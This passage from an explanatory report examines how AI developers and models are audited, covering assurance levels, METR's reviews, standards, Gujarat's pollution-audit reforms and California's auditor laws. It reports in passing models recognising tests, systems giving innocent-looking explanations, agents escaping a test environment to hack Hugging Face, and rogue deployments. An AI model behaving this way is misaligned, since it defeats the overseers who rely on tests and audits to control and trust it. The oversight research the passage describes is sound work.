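A company may also design its product to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception to US regulators in 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A more thorough test in the same laboratory might never have exposed it, because the cars were clean there.

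AI companies have at least as much opportunity to manipulate tests. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, that differed from the version it released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The ranking was not an audit, but an auditor who tests whatever the company supplies could likewise be given a different version from the one released. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests in advance can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also cite experiments in which researchers made harmful systems produce innocent-looking explanations of their decisions.

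In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues studied whether choosing better queries helps an auditor when a platform can adjust its model to answer those queries however it likes. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries estimates a gap between groups better than picking them at random, because the answers to some queries tell the auditor nothing about the answers to others.

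The remedy is to compare the audited system with the one in use, as the researchers did with the cars. For a hiring tool, the auditor could pick 100 recent applicants at random, get their résumés and original scores, and run the résumés through the system the vendor supplied. If that system scores 5% of applicants differently from the live one, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The vendor might have an innocent explanation, such as an update, but would have to give it. This check requires original scores that the vendor could not have altered, so it is best to get them from the employer or the applicants.

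### What limited and reasonable assurance can mean

Accountants have long had to state how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, reasonable assurance means the auditor has done enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for example "the company complied". Limited assurance takes less work and leaves more risk, and the auditor usually states the conclusion negatively, for example "nothing came to our attention to suggest the company did not comply".

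An auditor can have 95% statistical confidence in a test result but less than 95% confidence in how the model behaves in real use. Suppose an auditor has run enough tests to be almost certain that a model's failure rate in tests is low, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model recognised it was being tested. The tests alone can't justify more than about 80% confidence in how the model behaves in real use. Running ten times as many tests would make almost no difference, but finding a way to check whether the model recognised them might help a lot.

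The level of assurance an auditor can offer therefore varies with the claim:

| Claim | Assurance that seems possible now |
|---|---|
| The tool advanced women at 73% of men's rate from January to June | Reasonable, if the records are complete |
| The developer ran its required tests before release | Reasonable, if the auditor can check the original logs |
| The chatbot fails in under 0.1% of ordinary conversations | Reasonable for one version, if the auditor tests a random sample of real conversations |
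| The model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack | Limited, with a description of how hard the auditor tried |
| The model has no hidden tendency that could lead to a catastrophe | Neither; the auditor can only give a reasoned judgment |

Anthropic's risk report gives an example of a reasoned judgment. The company argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present across its behaviour and that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on several weaker arguments, including its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and its assessment of the models themselves. Weak arguments can together make a strong case if each could fail only for a separate reason. But if evaluation awareness had misled Anthropic about both its earlier and its current models, the first and third arguments would fail together.

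Readers of an audit may also have less reason to be confident in its conclusions than the auditor does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers can't check which interpretation is right, so a regulator who wanted to rely on METR's conclusions would need to see the evidence.

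## What does it mean to audit a developer and not only its model?

When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, it examined the company as well as its models. An auditor of a developer examines all the models the developer runs, including unreleased ones, the security around them, and how staff decide that a model is safe enough to use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to focus on the whole company, because an auditor can assess the model on sale correctly and still misjudge how much danger the company poses.

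### Risks outside the released model

Developers often use new models internally before customers get them, sometimes with wider permissions than the public product. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a testing environment, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger. Developers also keep many versions of each model, such as previews for partners and copies adapted for one customer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing only the most visible or best-behaved version.

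To judge the risk that a model will be stolen, an auditor has to find out who can reach its weights (its internal parameters) and what would stop them from taking a copy. The model's answers don't show this. A company may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store the weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

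Outsiders also can't see how a developer makes safety decisions. Suppose a model did badly on a safety test, and a manager lowered the pass mark to meet a launch date. The released model would give the same answers whether the pass mark had been lowered or had always been that low, so only records and staff could reveal the change. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about companies that certify too much of their own work under commercial pressure.

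Auditing the whole company can also count in its favour. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the company keeps it under strong controls, and testing the model alone would not reveal those controls.

### What the auditor examines

Under the January 2026 proposal, a frontier AI audit is a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Auditors need extensive but secure access to confidential information, so tests that anyone could run on a public product don't qualify. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, promotes audits of this kind.

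The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. To assess these risks, auditors would examine the company's models and the software around them, its governance, and its computing hardware.

A safety audit can include records of a developer's hardware use, which can expose a model that the company hasn't mentioned. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in several state laws. If the developer can account for only 90% of a year's computing, the missing 10% equals about 36 days, which is enough to train a secret model above that threshold. To rule that out, the auditor would have to trace more than 92% of the computing.

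### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their levels AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level adds to the access of the one below.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; a few key staff | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; other models |
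| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Word probabilities; samples of logs; computing records; records of safety decisions; staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | The company carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
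| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; training data; unannounced inspections by separate teams | The company kept to a computing limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | New methods of evasion; compromised chips |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company might count as leading if, in the past year, it has produced a system within three months of the state of the art. AAL-4 might be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would worry that the other was cheating.

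At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust and learns mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit in some other fields. An audit of the developer really begins at AAL-2, where the auditor compares what staff did with what the documents say. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if enough investment began soon.

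### Auditing one promise

Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to test every new model for dangerous biological ability before release, and to add safeguards if the model answers at least 70% of 200 expert questions correctly. An auditor working at AAL-2 has a few months to find out whether the developer kept this promise over the past year.

The auditor first has to settle what the developer's promise means, including whether a preview for selected customers counts as a release and how much further training makes a model "new". Companies revise their frameworks, so the auditor also needs the version that applied on each release date.

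The auditor then requests documents. They should start from a list of releases and look for the test behind each one, because a list of tests won't show which releases went untested. For each release, the auditor asks for the test plan, the raw results, the exact version of the model tested, the release checklist and the record of who approved the release. Computing records help show whether the list of releases is complete.

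The auditor interviews the scientist who ran the test, the manager who approved the release, and an engineer the auditor picked from the organisation chart. Concrete questions work best, such as when the result arrived and whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch. If the scientist remembers sending the result a week after the launch, the auditor checks the date on the file.

The auditor also repeats the test. Suppose the company recorded 124 correct answers (62%) and the auditor records 128 (64%) from the same version of the model. Ordinary variation between runs could easily explain a difference of four answers. But when the auditor switches off the model's refusals and gives it a search tool, the model answers 148 questions correctly (74%).

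The conclusion depends on what turns up:

| Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Every release has a test of the right version, and repeated tests give similar scores | The developer kept its promise |
| The company tested an early version and then trained it for three more weeks | The developer broke its promise, unless the framework allows this |
| The model scores 74% under better conditions | The developer ran a test, but the test was too weak to trigger safeguards that the model needed |
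| Staff used the model internally for two months before the test | The developer kept its promise, but the promise does not cover internal use |
| The company withholds the results without a good reason | The auditor cannot confirm the claim and should draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues recommend |

The second finding is a realistic concern because developers often keep training a model after its early tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

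### What outside reviewers have done

Government institutes have mostly tested models. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues say that developers have fixed safety problems the institutes found. Developers take part voluntarily, and in a few cases the institutes have also seen internal documents.

METR has examined companies' safety arguments more directly, by reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR judges whether the evidence supports the claims Anthropic chooses to make. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed after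 seeing unredacted drafts of the report. Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

Later reviews were more critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's February 2026 report had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes closest of these reviews to a finding on whether a developer followed its own rules. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

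According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of that report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Access to the private version mattered because people who read only the public one would have been more certain than the company was that the figure was below 2.

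METR's visit to Anthropic that autumn was unusually long. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The visit's length and interviews resemble AAL-2, but METR was answering a single question about research speed, a much narrower task than auditing the company.

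METR's pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.1 was brief. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview, and had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest exercise so far, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it withstand serious efforts to stop it.

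The companies could not veto this public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one took part and withdrew. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not especially relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls.

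In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI had a lot of influence over what such assessors examine. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company had already published four areas and seven principles for them.

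In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluator groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The list is a serious restriction because the people most likely to know about a problem that management has missed may not be on it.

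None of these reviewers checked a whole frontier AI framework promise by promise. Outside researchers tried something similar by scoring 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives the average score as 53%, but only 17% for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The researchers had to rely on public information, so they couldn't tell whether a zero meant poor security or good security that the company keeps secret, but an auditor inside the company could.

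### Cost, leaks and too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Leading developers can afford this. Staff time and delays may bother them more, and these burdens put companies that volunteer at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. A developer can decline an audit unless a statute requires one, as in Illinois. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, but admit that this would miss developers that don't sell to governments.

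Auditors who work for several developers could also reveal one developer's secrets to another, even by accident. A company can limit the damage by dividing sensitive material among auditors so that nobody sees all of it, but the person who reads a worrying test result may then never see the email that explains it. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its secrets, but so far only on small systems.

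The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. Auditing a single developer may take experts in machine learning, biology, computer security and corporate governance. METR took part in most of the work described above. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor bring in specialists from other firms and universities. They also warn that auditors will cut corners if demand exceeds supply by too much, which is a good reason to phase in any requirement.

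### Companies that write their own criteria

A more basic objection is that developers write many of the promises against which auditors judge them. A promise to "consider biological risks" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a particular biology test with a particular pass mark. Audits could therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises, or to rewrite awkward ones before an audit.

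Brundage and colleagues say that existing rules generally require developers to have safety policies but set few standards for what those policies must achieve. In their assessment, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour and leave out social harms such as emotional dependence, while the EU's code of practice fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour.

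Checking a company's own promises is still worthwhile, because customers and investors rely on them and a false one can mislead people badly. If the promises are vague, the auditor can report separately on whether the company kept them and whether they were adequate. If the company has rewritten its framework, the auditor can apply the version in force at the time and list the changes. Brundage and colleagues mention, without endorsing, a more ambitious proposal in which governments set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies find efficient ways of meeting it. The developer would then no longer set the most important criterion, but auditors would need much better measures of catastrophic risk to apply it.

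AI companies may soon hire auditors before they have standards to be audited against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts in December could point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but would then be judging the company against standards the auditor had helped to write.

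## Who audits the auditors, and against what standards?

Most published standards for AI cover how a company should organise its work or how an auditor should conduct an audit. Few set a level of performance that an AI system must reach. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls current efforts at AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, so a company that claims to "meet international standards" could mean several very different things.

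### Certifying a company's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for how companies manage AI. It covers a company's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risks. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls from a list and explain why it left any out, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. Certification firms, not ISO, issue the certificates, which usually last three years, and make a shorter visit each year.

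Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool applies for certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier checks that somebody is responsible for managing bias, that staff test each new version and that they act on the results. The vendor's policy is to investigate any impact ratio below 0.7, so when the tool scores 0.73, nobody investigates. A good certifier would ask why the vendor chose 0.7 when American agencies have long used 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, but the standard contains no figure of its own. The vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate while its tool fails the four-fifths rule.

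The certificate still gives customers some information that a single test can't, because a vendor that tests every version is more likely to notice if an update makes the tool worse. For a frontier developer, procedures are a weaker guide to how its models behave. When Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, customers could infer that the company had procedures for managing risk, but not that its models would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

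ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how to decide the length of an audit. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against these requirements, sometimes by watching it conduct an audit. In many countries, firms can sell certificates without accreditation, so customers should check whether a certifier is accredited.

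### Rules for the auditor's work

ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard that distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance, governs the auditor's work rather than the company's. The auditor must be independent, gather enough evidence for the level of assurance offered, and explain the conclusion in writing. Before accepting the job, the auditor must also judge whether the criteria are suitable, including whether they are relevant, complete and neutral. An auditor should probably decline a job that only involves confirming that a developer "thought about safety".

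An assurance report can cover a company's procedures or an AI system's behaviour. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring tools, lists a company's risk assessment and a hiring algorithm's decisions as possible subjects. A favourable report on the risk assessment might look as official as one on the decisions, but it would not establish that the decisions were fair.

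### American and European frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary advice. It groups AI risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a company can describe itself as "aligned with NIST" without having passed any assessment. An auditor can turn parts of the framework into criteria, but has to supply the details and pass marks. The framework's contents also depend on politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

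The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These cover high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and address issues including data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. They focus on risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company more freedom to decide which risks matter. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October, they released a draft on quality management for comment and adopted faster procedures, hoping to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026.

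| Standard | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working system for managing AI risks | Whether any particular model is safe or fair | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier is competent to judge such a system | Whether the companies it certifies make good products | Published July 2025 |
| ISAE 3000 | The auditor had enough evidence for the stated conclusion | Anything outside the chosen criteria | In use; main text from 2013 |
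| NIST framework | There is no official pass | Whether the company follows the advice | Published January 2023; revision ordered July 2025 |
| European standards | The system meets detailed requirements based on the AI Act | Frontier models, which have a separate code of practice | In development |

None of these sets a pass mark for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes "confirmatory" assessments, which check how a developer did its own tests, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. Existing standards are enough for confirmatory assessments because the auditor is mostly checking the developer's work. Robustness assessments also require someone to decide what result would be good enough.

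Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want to go further. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, the non-profit group that sponsored California's law on IVOs, describes verification as "an independent crash test" of AI products rather than an audit of promises. But a crash test needs an agreed speed and limit on injuries to the dummy. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* accepts the need for such standards. It prefers proposals in which the government sets the safety outcomes over OpenAI's proposal, in which the government would set only the auditing method. Government-set outcomes would stop developers from choosing low pass marks, but nobody has yet written those outcomes in a form that an auditor could measure.

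### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors can also apply a good standard dishonestly. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports problems may lose a client. NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes a comment that the market, if it has any effect, probably encourages lax audits.

The best evidence on auditing the auditors comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have to submit an audit every year. Audit teams already needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000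 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a reformed system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
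- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some of the other plants near the end, which allowed them to compare what auditors reported with what the engineers found:

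| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported readings just below the limit. For particles in smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more willing to report violations at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement can't have come just from finding more honest auditors.

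The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

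The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

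Pooled pay would be the easiest reform to copy. A government could charge every frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, reports that Anthropic has suggested pooled or government funding for evaluators. This would particularly help small organisations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many of them risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Pooled pay would not make them fully independent, because they would still rely on developers for access. METR, for example, took no payment for its long visit to Anthropic, but it still needs developers to give it access.

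Random assignment works less well with few auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, each would expect to audit the same developer again soon and have some reason to stay on good terms with it. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from dropping an auditor after a bad report. It is better suited to audits of hiring tools, because far more firms can calculate an impact ratio.

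Back-checks depend on the audit question having a right answer. A second auditor with the same hiring records should get the same selection rates, so a government could cheaply recheck a random fifth of bias audits. At a frontier developer, a second team could rerun a stored test or compare a conclusion with the interview notes. But two honest teams might disagree about whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, and paying auditors for agreeing with the second team would mostly teach them to guess its opinion.

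Rechecking also works less well when an auditor does few audits. If an auditor in Gujarat faked ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the engineers would recheck at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor who does two frontier audits a year, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, has only a 36% chance of being rechecked that year. Inspectors would do better to recheck a sample of the findings in every audit.

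LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most IVO proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully. This incentive is strong for harms an insurer can afford to cover. It is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital, and it disappears for harms that courts don't hold the developer liable for.

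### What finance changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client, but the Houston partners who handled the account had much more at stake. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

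The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms that audit public companies must register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects a sample of each firm's audits and can fine or ban auditors. The act also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

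The company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but that the reform failed. Inspections haven't eliminated poor work either. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

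The ban on consulting would suit AI well, since the same few firms may offer to fix a hiring tool and then audit it. Inspections would be harder to copy, because the oversight board's inspectors can compare an auditor's files with detailed rules on what evidence is enough. Frontier AI has no comparable rule on how hard an auditor must try to get a dangerous answer out of a model before concluding that the model can't give one. Good inspectors would also need much the same expertise as the auditors, who are already scarce.

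Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* reports one commenter's view that AI audits should therefore stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would make auditors' conclusions easier to defend, but it would push auditors to check whether a developer ran a test rather than judge whether the model is safe.

### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for expert auditors, "independent verification organization" (IVO), and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to have an audit, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

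Under SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how an auditor can become an IVO. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether they can assess AI risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A developer can still hire a different IVO the following year.

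The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must take account of failures to follow standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. A separate clause covers the use of audits as evidence in lawsuits.

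Under the text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition fits an audit of a developer's safety procedures better than a test of its model, so an organisation that only tests models may not have to register.

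The main conflict rules are as follows:

- An auditor can't take the job if it has an interest or relationship likely to impair its independence. A reasonable fee doesn't count as one.
- An auditor can't audit anything that it designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on the audit may look for or accept a job with the client until it is over.
- The auditor can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

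An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait a year before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final law lets them take one as soon as the audit ends, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

Registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must describe any important gaps in their access. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the Attorney General, after a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the conflict rules above, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

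| | Gujarat experiment | US financial audits since 2002 | California's AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The company's independent directors | The company |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The company | Usually the company |
| Who rechecks the work? | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | Inspectors review a sample of audits | The agency may investigate complaints |
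| What can a bad auditor lose? | Pay, and possibly certification | Money, and the right to audit public companies | Its registration or IVO status |

California has adopted conflict-of-interest rules much like those in finance, but has not required routine inspections of auditors. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a client that gets an undeservedly good report has no reason to complain. The auditor's employees might complain, and AB 1405 forbids the auditor to retaliate against them. The Partnership on AI recommends more active oversight of people who do this work, including regular competence assessments and peer review. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt further professional standards, so it could add something similar, though money may be an obstacle. The agency estimated that even the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according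 to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

### A registry before standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's witness called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors. In a joint letter quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 813, the Chamber and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

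The software industry had made nearly the same objection a year earlier. In *AB 1405* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that AI audit firms already existed, largely because of New York City's law on hiring tools, and that auditors could borrow methods from other safety-critical fields. It added that developers' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated. The committee thought best practices would develop as audits became more common, and that a registry would help.

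This reply is convincing about auditors' conduct. An auditor can disclose its methods, keep its evidence and refuse to audit its own work without an agreed measure of AI risk. In their letter, the trade groups themselves ask for oversight of auditors and a guarantee of their independence, and AB 1405 provides some of both. Borrowed methods are less useful for judging auditors' competence. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none are available, the agency can remove an auditor for lying but will find it hard to show that an honest auditor tested too little.

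As late as July 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to publish the missing standards, both minimum ones for complying with state law and more demanding ones for safety. The Chamber also objected to the commission, arguing that seven people could not have the expertise to cover every industry that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

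The working groups can draw on far more expertise than seven commissioners could, but the companies will help choose the standards they are audited against. The groups also have some time, because the ban on unregistered audits doesn't start until 2029. Standards for auditing hiring tools could well be ready by then. If standards for frontier models aren't, a developer will be able to choose a registered auditor that is independent and keeps good records, but the registration won't show whether that auditor can find a dangerous flaw.

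## Which AI laws require audits, and what do they demand?

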